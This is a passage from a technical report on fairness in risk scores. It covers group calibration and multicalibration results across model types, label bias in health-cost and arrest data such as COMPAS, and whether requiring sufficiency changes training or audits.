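The two scales can rank groups differently. Suppose an auditor finds an error of 0.01 (about 7σ) in a group of 100,000 people and an error of 0.10 (about 3σ) in a group of 200. An auditor who ranks groups by strength of evidence will start with the large group, where the error hardly matters, while one who ranks them by size of error will start with the small group and run a greater risk of mistaking noise for a real error.

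### A comparison across model types

The broadest study is by Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They trained models in the ordinary way on nine datasets, measured calibration within groups, and then tried to improve it with multicalibration algorithms, which search for groups with miscalibrated scores and correct those scores. They ran these algorithms more than 45,000 times. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women, seniors or unmarried people over 30, and every group made up at least 0.5% of the data.

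Their main measure is **worst-group calibration error**. They compute the calibration error within each group, which is roughly the average distance between the score and the outcome rate at that score, and report the largest value. A result of 0.08 means that scores for the worst-calibrated group are off by about 8 percentage points on average. They use a version that smooths over neighbouring scores to avoid choosing bins, and also report a version with ten bins.

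Taking the maximum stops a large, well-calibrated group from hiding a small, badly calibrated one. It also makes the measure sensitive to chance, because the largest of 15 noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Five of the datasets are tables of the kind that banks and public agencies use:

- **Medical visits**: whether a US household makes at least ten medical visits (11,079 records).
- **Income**: whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 (195,665 records).
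- **Marketing**: whether a client of a Portuguese bank agrees to a deposit after a phone call (45,211 records).
- **Mortgages**: whether a lender in Texas accepts an application (114,185 records).
- **Card default**: whether a credit card holder in Taiwan defaults (30,000 records).

The table gives the results of ordinary training without any correction. The first number in each cell is the calibration error for everyone together, and the second is the error in the worst group.

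| Model | Medical visits | Income | Marketing | Mortgages | Card default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.024 / 0.086 | 0.012 / 0.058 | 0.012 / 0.046 | 0.049 / 0.092 | 0.020 / 0.061 |
| Random forest | 0.021 / 0.083 | 0.011 / 0.046 | 0.015 / 0.038 | 0.038 / 0.088 | 0.020 / 0.051 |
| Logistic regression | 0.022 / 0.083 | 0.015 / 0.063 | 0.030 / 0.053 | 0.016 / 0.101 | 0.015 / 0.056 |
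| Decision tree | 0.047 / 0.166 | 0.016 / 0.059 | 0.022 / 0.069 | 0.018 / 0.055 | 0.031 / 0.089 |
| Support vector machine | 0.072 / 0.186 | 0.109 / 0.135 | 0.053 / 0.106 | 0.072 / 0.088 | 0.091 / 0.118 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.164 / 0.287 | 0.109 / 0.149 | 0.093 / 0.197 | 0.126 / 0.165 | 0.108 / 0.137 |

Neural networks, random forests and logistic regression generally did best. Their overall errors were at most 0.05, and their worst-group errors were between about 0.04 and 0.10. On the medical data, no multicalibration algorithm produced a statistically significant reduction in these three models' worst-group errors. On the income, marketing and card data, the reductions were mostly around 0.01. Hansen and colleagues conclude that models calibrated overall after ordinary training tend to be calibrated within groups too.

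The other models did worse for reasons that the theory explains. Naive Bayes treats the features as unrelated once the outcome is known, so it counts overlapping evidence more than once and produces extreme scores. The support vector machine gave only yes-or-no answers, which the researchers treated as scores of 1 and 0. Its overall error with ten bins is therefore the share of people it misclassified, for example 14.3% on the medical data.

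### Which errors needed a correction by group?

For naive Bayes, most of the calibration error within groups came from miscalibration across the whole population. Isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts scores without using group membership, cut the worst-group calibration error from 0.287 to 0.122 on the medical data and from 0.197 to 0.047 on the marketing data. Accuracy rose on both datasets.

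On the mortgage data, by contrast, logistic regression had a worst-group error of 0.101, even though its overall error was only 0.016, about the same as on the income data. Isotonic regression reduced the overall error to 0.007 but the worst-group error only to 0.087. A multicalibration algorithm, which could treat groups differently, reduced the worst-group error to 0.040 without lowering accuracy. Naive Bayes showed the same pattern, with a worst-group error of 0.116 after isotonic regression and 0.059 after multicalibration.

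Hansen and colleagues suggest that ordinary training did worse on the mortgage data because the task was harder. This explanation fits the neural network and the random forest, whose overall errors were also higher than on most other tables. It doesn't fit logistic regression, which looked well calibrated overall but not when the researchers examined groups. A linear model can get every group's average right and still misjudge how risk varies within a group, so overall calibration did not reveal the problem.

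Some of the reported improvements are less impressive than they look. The researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest worst-group error, and the options included runs with no trained model, where the algorithm started from a score of 0.5 for everyone. On the income data, one algorithm has the same results for naive Bayes, the support vector machine and the decision tree, with a worst-group error of 0.063 and an accuracy of 61.5%. The original models were 75% to 80% accurate. The run without a model probably had the lowest worst-group error in all three cases, which would mean the algorithm built a crude score from scratch instead of repairing a good one.

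A model's scores can still be wrong even if an algorithm fails to improve them. The smallest group in the medical data has 704 members, of whom about 140 would be in the test set. With so few people, chance alone can produce an error of several points, and an algorithm has little data to learn a correction from. Hansen and colleagues' margins of error don't account for chance in who was in the test set, because they repeated the training on five random splits but used the same test set each time.

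The choice of groups mattered even more. The researchers repeated the medical experiment with the same models but different groups, the smallest of which had 124 members, about 25 of them in the test set. The uncorrected models' worst-group errors ranged from 0.18 to 0.27, higher than before for every model except naive Bayes, although overall calibration was unchanged. With 25 people, even a perfectly calibrated score would typically miss the group's outcome rate by around 9 points, so these errors include a lot of noise as well as real miscalibration.

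### Images and text

The other four datasets are larger, with 200,000 to 456,000 examples, and the models are bigger neural networks. Multicalibration helped more often on these datasets. The table gives the worst-group error before and after correction by either isotonic regression or the original multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration |
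|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, tumour tissue | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet-121, tumour tissue | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| Vision transformer, hair colour | 0.068 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-50, hair colour | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Multicalibration clearly reduced the error in five of the six cases, though in the last of those five accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.8%. For toxic comments, a correction that ignored groups did at least as well. The groups in that case were comments that mentioned, for example, Muslims, Black people or women. Human raters labelled 36% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so base rates differed widely. Even so, the uncorrected model was off by only about 6 points in its worst group.

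These results may be compatible with Błasiok and colleagues' theorem, even though it implies that large networks should be the ones that need no correction. The theorem assumes a nearly minimal loss, which ordinary training may not reach. Hansen and colleagues suggest that their networks had not learned to recognise the groups well enough. The amount of data may also matter, because multicalibration algorithms need many examples, and a large test set can reveal an improvement that would be lost in the noise on a small one. Predictions on the tables may therefore contain errors of a similar size that nobody could correct or even detect.

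The tumour data are the closest of these tests to clinical practice. The groups were the individual slides and the five hospitals that supplied the tissue, which shows that the relevant groups need not be demographic. The vision transformer's overall error was 0.022, but its error in the worst group was more than three times as large. A hospital that relied on the overall figure could be misled about its own patients. Clinical scores can also be miscalibrated by race when the developer predicts the wrong outcome, as happened with an American algorithm that predicted health costs instead of illness.

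### Models in production

Experience at Meta suggests that companies' models also need correcting, even though companies train on far more data than these researchers had. Tax and colleagues developed MCGrad, which takes a finished model and trains decision trees to correct its scores, using the model's score as one of the features. Users have to supply a list of features, but they don't have to list the groups. If the first correction doesn't lower the loss on held-out data, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged.

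Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In a test of more than 120 models on one internal platform, MCGrad lowered log loss for 88.7% of them and expected calibration error for 86.0%. In separate live tests, it did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than Platt scaling, a correction that ignores groups.

The log loss and calibration figures describe whole populations, so they do not show how far off the scores were for women or for any ethnic group. But MCGrad can lower the expected loss only if the original scores were wrong for some identifiable people, so ordinary training had left correctable errors in most of these models. The comparison with Platt scaling indicates that adjusting everyone's scores with the same formula would not have removed all of these errors. The percentages show how many models improved but not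 by how much, so the errors could have been small. They could also lie in groups that nobody would think to protect, such as users of a certain kind of device.

### Language models as risk scores

A language model can produce a risk score without being trained to predict that outcome. For example, a user can describe a person in words, ask whether that person earns more than a certain amount, and read off the probability the model assigns to each answer. The argument that links low loss to calibration then applies only indirectly, because the developer minimised the loss on text in general and not on this prediction.

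*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tests such scores with US census data on more than 3.2 million people. Its software turns each person's survey answers into a written description. The results depend on how the developer trained the model and how the user asks:

- Models trained only to predict text overstated the uncertainty when they answered multiple-choice questions, so their scores were too close to the middle.
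- Models that developers had trained further to follow instructions made the opposite error and gave scores that were too extreme.
- Asking these instruction-tuned models to state a probability in a chat made their scores much better calibrated, but slightly less predictive.

The first finding differs from that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text were reliably calibrated when they answered briefly. They tested how often a model's favoured answer to a question was right, whereas here the model has to estimate how common an outcome is among people who fit a description. A model's confidence in its answers can be well calibrated even if it gives poor estimates of, for example, how many 40-year-old electricians earn more than $50,000. The tests also date from 2024, and current models may do better.

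These findings concern overall calibration. A model that exaggerates everyone's probabilities in the same way can still satisfy sufficiency. Sufficiency fails only if the distortion differs between groups, for example because the model's training text described some groups less often or less accurately. An auditor can detect such a difference only by comparing each group's outcome rate at the same score, for the particular model and way of asking.

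## What if the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the one that matters?

The calibration tests described so far compare scores with recorded outcomes, which may differ from the outcomes that matter. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its data show only whom the police arrested again. Training brings a score close to sufficiency for the recorded outcome. If the errors in that outcome differ between groups, the same score will generally violate sufficiency for the true outcome. Researchers call such errors **label bias**, because a model's "labels" are the recorded outcomes it learns from.

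### How a calibrated score goes wrong

Suppose doctors diagnose everyone in group a who has a certain disease, but only 75% of the people in group b who have it, and never diagnose a healthy person. A model trained on these diagnoses is perfectly calibrated by group, so in each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have a diagnosis. In group a, 30% of the people with that score have the disease, but in group b the true rate is 0.3/0.75, or 40%, because a quarter of those who are ill were never diagnosed.

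The difference grows with the score. At a score of 0.6, 60% of group a and 80% of group b are ill. More data or a larger model would not help, because either would only bring the score closer to the probability of a diagnosis.

Using group membership can make matters worse, as it can with selective labels, where outcomes are missing rather than wrong. Suppose 40% of the people with certain symptoms are ill in both groups, but only 30% of those in group b are diagnosed. A model that uses group membership gives them 0.4 in group a and 0.3 in group b. A model without it gives them all the same score, but an audit based on diagnoses would find that this model violates sufficiency.

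In general, let m be the share of true cases that the records miss, and f the share of people without the outcome whom the records wrongly show as having it. If the true rate at some score is t, the recorded rate is r = (1 − m)t + f(1 − t), and therefore

t = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

If m or f differs between groups, the same recorded rate implies different true rates, except at no more than one score where the errors cancel. Suppose the records are accurate for group a, but for group b they miss 30% of true outcomes (m = 0.3) and wrongly record an outcome in 10% of the other cases (f = 0.1). At a recorded rate of 25%, the true rate is 25% in both groups. In group b, however, a recorded rate of 55% means a true rate of 75%, and a recorded rate of 16% means a true rate of only 10%. The score therefore understates group b's risk above 25% and overstates it below.

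### When equal errors do no damage

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove a theorem about this problem for outcomes with any number of classes. They assume that the chance of a recording error depends only on the true outcome and the group, so in the disease example, doctors would have to miss mild and severe cases equally often. They also assume that the records contain some information about the true outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome means that m + f is not 1.

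The theorem traces the sufficiency gap to two sources. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, the difference between the true rates at a given score is

t_b − t_a = (r_b − r_a)/(1 − m_b − f_b) + [ (r_a − f_b)/(1 − m_b − f_b) − (r_a − f_a)/(1 − m_a − f_a) ].

The first term is the difference between the recorded rates, magnified by the errors in group b. The second comes from the difference in error rates, and it can remain even if the score is perfectly sufficient for the recorded outcome. In the disease example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.1. (Zhang and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead. Their formula gives the population a single set of error rates, which is a simplification, because the mix of groups changes from score to score.)

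If error rates are the same in every group, a score that is sufficient for the recorded outcome is also sufficient for the true one. If doctors missed a quarter of cases in both groups, 40% of the people in each group who score 0.3 would be ill, and relabelling the scores would restore calibration. But equal errors still magnify any gap between groups that training leaves. If the records miss half of all cases in both groups, a difference of 3 percentage points in recorded rates at the same score becomes a difference of 6 points in true rates.

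### Correcting for known error rates

Zhang and colleagues also propose reducing the gap by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty estimates how much information group membership adds about the true outcome once the score is known. Since the true outcomes are unknown, the method calculates this estimate from the recorded outcomes and each group's error rates.

They tested the method on eight datasets. For four of these, they treated the outcomes as true and then corrupted them in one group only. In one test on the Adult income data, for example, they relabeled 75% of the high-earning women as low earners. The table gives the sufficiency gap for the true outcome in tests of this kind.

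| Dataset | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Trained on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Income (census survey) | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| Violent crime by community | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.046 |

The penalty reduced the gap in all four cases, although the results varied considerably between runs. The researchers report reductions of up to 7.2%, which matches a drop of 7.2 percentage points (from 0.100 to 0.028) in a harsher test on the Adult data that reversed 75% of women's outcomes. In that test, the model without the penalty ranked high earners above low earners barely more often than chance.

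These tests favoured the method, because the researchers gave it the correct error rates and used true outcomes to choose its settings. When it had to estimate the error rates, the penalty still generally reduced the gap, but improved predictions less. Estimating these rates is impossible in general without further information or assumptions.

The other four datasets contained real recording errors. On three of them, ordinary training already produced a gap below 0.01, so there was almost nothing to correct. The fourth covered only 856 students, and ordinary training produced a gap of 0.050. A model trained on the true outcomes had the same gap, so much of it may be noise from the small test set. There is therefore little evidence that the method helps with real label bias.

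### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known case of a poor stand-in is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs, without using race as a feature.

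| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was roughly calibrated by race for costs, but not for illness. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that they were sicker at the same score.

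The two results are compatible because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get, even for people with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce how much care Black patients receive. An accurate prediction of costs therefore understated their needs.

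To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but their judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who actually enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores.

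Changing the outcome the model predicted had a much larger effect. In the researchers' own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Predicting a combination of health and costs instead reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

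### More features can make the problem worse

When outcomes are recorded accurately, adding features generally improves a model and helps it approach sufficiency. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding features can do the opposite when there is label bias. They trained two models to predict costs on a synthetic version of the same hospital data. One used 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size tested, the smaller model selected more Black patients and found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

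They prove that removing a feature reduces the squared error for the true outcome if, among people whose other features are the same, that feature is positively related to the recorded outcome and negatively related to the true one, or the reverse. (This version assumes that the model's prediction is linear in the feature.) Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, they are less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests would then use the neighbourhood to give a higher score to the person who is less likely to offend.

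### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

The evidence that COMPAS is approximately calibrated by race concerns new arrests, not new crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that this makes the tool biased, because social biases distort the relationship between offending and arrest. Arrest data are more misleading for some crimes than for others.

The evidence of bias is strongest for drug crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. A score calibrated for drug arrests would therefore tend to overstate Black people's offending relative to white people's.

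Many researchers consider arrests for violent crime more reliable, partly because police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. Black people made up 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes in the US in 2018, compared with 13% of the population (Beck, 2021, *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*). This difference alone does not show whether police arrest offenders of one race more readily. Earlier studies found that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes roughly matched victims' descriptions of offenders, which suggests that offenders of different races are, on average, about equally likely to be arrested.

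Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
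|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities that trust the police less may cooperate less.

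These differences can distort a risk score considerably. Suppose everyone who reoffends commits one simple assault, and a score of 0.13 is calibrated for rearrest in both cities. The true rate of reoffending at that score would be 24% in Nashville and 50% in Memphis. The chance of arrest also varies with the type of crime and the victim, so the errors do not fit the assumption behind Zhang and colleagues' method either, at least for groups defined by race.

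Rearrest scores may understate Black defendants' offending relative to white defendants' for violent crime, but they probably overstate it for drug crime. A score for rearrest on any charge mixes these errors, so the direction of its overall error is hard to predict.

### Evidence from outside the records

No test on the recorded data alone can settle such questions. In the disease example, the features, scores, groups and recorded diagnoses would be the same if doctors had missed nobody and group b were healthier, so every calibration test would give the same result. Collecting more records of the same kind would not change this.

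An auditor can still calculate how much label bias it would take to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS. They assumed that the records were accurate for Black defendants but missed reoffending by 12% of white defendants, enough to make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. Even with equal base rates, the disparities grew for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders across scores.

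About 59% of the white defendants whom ProPublica counted as higher risk were rearrested, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. If the white defendants who reoffended without being rearrested had scores like those of other white defendants with no new arrest, the true reoffending rate among higher-risk white defendants would be about 67%. If they had scores like those of white defendants who were rearrested, it would be about 77%. In either case, a higher-risk score would mean a greater chance of reoffending for white defendants than for Black defendants, and COMPAS would be biased against Black defendants even by the standard its makers had used to defend it.

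To find out which assumption is right, researchers need a separate measure of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting it for a subset of people if measuring everyone is too expensive. They cite examples from policing. Katherine Beckett and colleagues used surveys and fieldwork in Seattle to estimate who delivered illegal drugs, and found that Black people who did so were more likely to be arrested than white people who did, because the police concentrated on certain areas. William Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods where people sped equally often.

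For violent crime, the main outside source is the National Crime Victimization Survey, which records crimes against a sample of US households, including crimes they did not report to the police. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent incidents. Researchers can use the survey to find differences in average arrest rates, but correcting an individual risk score also requires knowing how often the same person reoffends. Surveys of people's own offending can help with this, but most cover young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia, and their results may not hold for older defendants elsewhere.

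## If training gives sufficiency anyway, does requiring it change anything?

Because ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency, some researchers doubt that a rule requiring it would achieve anything. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary training already produces scores that nearly satisfy sufficiency.
2. A requirement that current practice already meets changes nothing.
3. Requiring sufficiency therefore cannot remedy whatever is wrong with current practice.

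The argument applies to scores but not to yes-or-no decisions. Applying a single cutoff to everyone's scores preserves independence and separation, but Benger and Ligett point out that it generally doesn't preserve sufficiency. Requiring sufficiency of decisions is therefore a real constraint that sometimes has drawbacks.

For scores, the answer depends on whether the requirement is used as a constraint that developers build into training, a test that auditors run on finished scores, or a moral standard.

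### How the claim changed

Liu and colleagues made the argument most forcefully in the first version of their paper, posted in August 2018 as *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning*. In that version, they claimed that requiring calibration cannot address concerns about existing practice, and that training achieves even multicalibration without an added constraint.

In the final version, Liu and colleagues discuss calibration for a given group attribute and no longer promise it for arbitrarily complex collections of groups. They conclude that calibration is an appropriate notion of fairness only where we expect unconstrained learning to be fair, given enough data. They now write that focusing on calibration alone is "likely insufficient" to mitigate the harms of unconstrained learning. This is a weaker claim, because a requirement can be insufficient and still have some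 effect.

The final version also includes a theorem about what training gives up. It measures violations of separation by comparing the average score of people with a given outcome in one group with the average for everyone with that outcome. The separation gap is the average size of this difference. For the best possible score, it is at least

E[Var(Y | X, A)] / Var(Y) × E|p_A − p|,

where p_A is the base rate of a person's group and p is the overall base rate. The first factor is the share of the variation in outcomes that the features and the group leave unexplained. In the example at the start of this report, with base rates of 30% and 50%, the bound is 0.83 × 0.1, or about 0.083, if the score is the best possible one. The actual gap is exactly this large, and more data would not reduce it.

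If the trouble with current practice is unequal error rates, requiring sufficiency will not help, because a sufficient score can still have them. The same is true of any other defect a sufficient score can have. This part of the argument is sound regardless of how often training produces sufficiency.

In their textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan similarly write that imposing calibration is "not much of an intervention" where the features reveal group membership. The survey *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) repeats the point and adds that calibration is also weak because a developer can manipulate a score while keeping it calibrated. Someone who sees only the scores and outcomes cannot detect the manipulation.

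### Four ways to score the same applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In both groups, half have a good payment record and repay 95% of the time, while the other half repay 55% of the time. The lender approves everyone who scores above 6/7, or about 0.857. The table compares four ways of scoring these applicants.

| Method | Scores in group a | Scores in group b | Calibrated by group? | Approved in a and b | Excess risk (squared loss) |
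|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use payment records for everyone | 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.95 or 0.55 | Yes | 500 and 500 | 0 |
| Give everyone the average | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes | 0 and 0 | 0.04 |
| Ignore payment records in group b | 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.75 | Yes | 500 and 0 | 0.02 |
| Subtract 0.1 from scores in group b | 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.85 or 0.45 | No | 500 and 0 | 0.005 |

Giving everyone the average as their score is calibrated by group here because the two groups have the same base rate. If the base rates differed, giving each person their own group's average would be calibrated instead.

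Ignoring payment records in group b does more harm. The groups are identical, yet the lender rejects everyone in group b, including 500 people who are as creditworthy as those it approves in group a. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 6, the lender also gives up 325 units of profit. Checking calibration wouldn't reveal any of this, because 75% of the people in group b who score 0.75 repay.

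Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, connect this strategy with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live where defaults are more common. A bank that scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, can then use a calibrated score to reject nearly all Black applicants. An inexperienced developer who leaves out important features can cause the same harm without meaning to.

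Giving everyone in a group the group's average score can also favour that group. In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Suppose a court detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 25%. If a tool estimated each Black defendant's risk individually but gave every white defendant a score of 12%, it would be calibrated by race, and the court would detain only Black defendants.

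Subtracting 0.1 from every score in group b leads to the same loan decisions as ignoring payment records, with only a quarter of the excess risk. Yet the subtraction fails the calibration test and ignoring payment records passes, so the test can detect a small distortion and miss a larger one. A test of sufficiency alone would miss both in this example. After the subtraction, the groups have no scores in common, so there are no people with equal scores to compare. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare the scores with the repayment rates, which would show that 95% of the people who score 0.85 repay.

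### As a constraint in training

Requiring sufficiency usually changes little for large groups that the features identify, because the prediction loss already penalises most violations. In other cases, such as when groups are small or the features don't reveal who belongs to them, training doesn't give sufficiency, so requiring it has an effect.

Requiring calibration most clearly makes a difference for small groups, because errors on them barely affect the average loss. If a model's scores are 0.1 too high for everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the population, correcting them lowers the average squared loss by only 0.0001. A developer might not notice the improvement, although an error of 0.1 could matter a great deal to the people in the group. A requirement that covers each group separately gives the developer a reason to collect more data on the small group or fit a better model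 for it.

The requirement also rules out some models that don't use group membership. A risk score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk, and Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have therefore adopted separate tools for women and men. Requiring sufficiency by sex would push other jurisdictions toward separate tools too, and could conflict with rules against using sex in decisions.

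Finally, the requirement limits how developers can pursue other fairness criteria. To equalise false positive rates, a developer could lower all the scores in the group with the higher rate, but this would break calibration. Two other methods would not:

- **Separate cutoffs.** The developer leaves the scores alone, and the decision-maker applies a different cutoff to each group. People with the same score then receive different decisions.
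- **Less informative scores.** The developer merges people with high and low risk and gives them all their average risk, which keeps the score calibrated.

Corbett-Davies and Goel tried merging Black defendants in this way in the Broward data. They measured predictive power as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The false positive rates became equal only when predictive power for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57. The court would then have detained some Black defendants because of chance in the merging rather than because they were the riskiest.

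*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when a calibrated score can give equal error rates using the same cutoff for every group. It also gives an algorithm that searches for the most accurate calibrated score with the smallest possible difference in error rates. Applied to COMPAS, the algorithm removed the disparities in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. In a lending application, it led to higher profits than leaving out sensitive features, and creditworthy people were more likely to get loans.

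This doesn't contradict the incompatibility theorem, because the score satisfies sufficiency while only the decisions satisfy separation. But a calibration requirement encourages developers to withhold information rather than shift scores, which isn't always an improvement.

### As an audit

The redundancy argument is weaker when calibration is used in audits, because a test that most developers pass can still catch those who fail. Outsiders often have access only to a model's scores, the outcomes and people's groups. *Relative notions of fairness* explains that they can't easily judge whether the model is as accurate as it could be, because that requires the features. They can still check whether it is calibrated. The chapter calls calibration a "sanity check" on how well a model has been optimised. A calibration test can also flag irrational discrimination, where a preference for one group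 distorts the scores.

Suppose the scores in both groups are spread over the whole range, and a lender secretly subtracts 0.1 from the score of everyone in group b. Among applicants who now score 0.80, 80% of those in group a repay, compared with 90% of those in group b. With 200 people from each group at that score, the difference would be almost three times its standard error, so an auditor would probably detect it.

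An audit for sufficiency is more useful if nearly every honestly and competently trained model passes, because a failure then suggests that something unusual has happened. A small sample or a change in the population can also cause a failure, so failing doesn't prove prejudice, but it gives the auditor a reason to ask for the features and the training data.

Audits can also cover predictions that don't come from training, and the redundancy argument doesn't apply to those. *Classification* gives the example of body mass index, which is a person's weight divided by the square of their height. It wasn't derived by minimising prediction loss, and it tends to overstate health risks for taller people. Other tools are built from data that may not represent the people they are used on. The Ohio Risk Assessment System, for example, was built from the records of 452 defendants in Ohio, and according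 to Corbett-Davies and Goel, jurisdictions across the United States were using it in 2018.

An auditor can test human judges in the same way if the judges state their estimates as numbers. If they only make decisions, comparing outcomes between groups has the infra-marginality problem described earlier.

Tools that report categories such as "low" and "high" risk pose a similar difficulty. Suppose a court tool sorts defendants as follows:

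| | Labelled low risk | Labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | Two thirds have a risk of 10%, one third 40% | All have a risk of 60% |
| Group b | All have a risk of 20% | Half have a risk of 40%, half 80% |

In both groups, 20% of the people labelled low risk and 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend, so the labels satisfy sufficiency. But the tool is discriminatory, because someone with a risk of 40% counts as low risk in group a and as high risk in group b. A cutoff of 50% for everyone would be even-handed but would violate sufficiency, because the high-risk label would mean a 60% risk in group a and an 80% risk in group b.

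Corbett-Davies and Goel describe this problem and offer a partial remedy. If a developer sorts accurate risk estimates into categories using the same cutoffs for everyone, people in a higher category always have a higher average risk than people in a lower one, whatever their groups. Rounding can therefore explain a discrepancy of at most one category. They put the COMPAS discrepancy between women and men at two points on its ten-point scale, which is too large for rounding to explain.

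### Multicalibration as a stronger requirement

An auditor could catch the lender that ignores payment records in group b by checking calibration within smaller groups. Among members of group b with a good record, everyone scores 0.75 but 95% repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, such as every group that can be described by four features.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* provides an algorithm for producing such scores. The developer chooses a tolerance α, a bin width λ and a collection of groups, each of which makes up at least a share γ of the population. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

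1. Give everyone a score of 0.5 and divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width λ.
2. Take one group and one bin, and find the members of the group whose current scores lie in that bin. Skip them if they make up less than a share αλ of the group.
3. Compare their average score with an estimate of their outcome rate. If the two differ by less than α/2, leave the scores alone. If they differ by more than α, correct them. In between, the algorithm may do either.
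4. To make a correction, add the difference to the score of each of these people, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no group needs a correction in any bin. Then give everyone in each bin that bin's average score.

In the lending example, suppose the collection contains only groups a and b. The algorithm raises everyone's score from 0.5 to 0.75 and stops, and the lender rejects everyone. If the collection also contains the groups with and without good payment records, the algorithm then corrects their scores to 0.95 and 0.55 respectively, and reaches the best possible score.

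Because groups overlap, correcting one can spoil the calibration of another. But each correction reduces the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities by at least α³λγ/16. That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so the algorithm must stop after at most 4/(α³λγ) corrections.

#### Data and computing time

If λ is about equal to α, the number of people with known outcomes that the algorithm needs is at most of the order of

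log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

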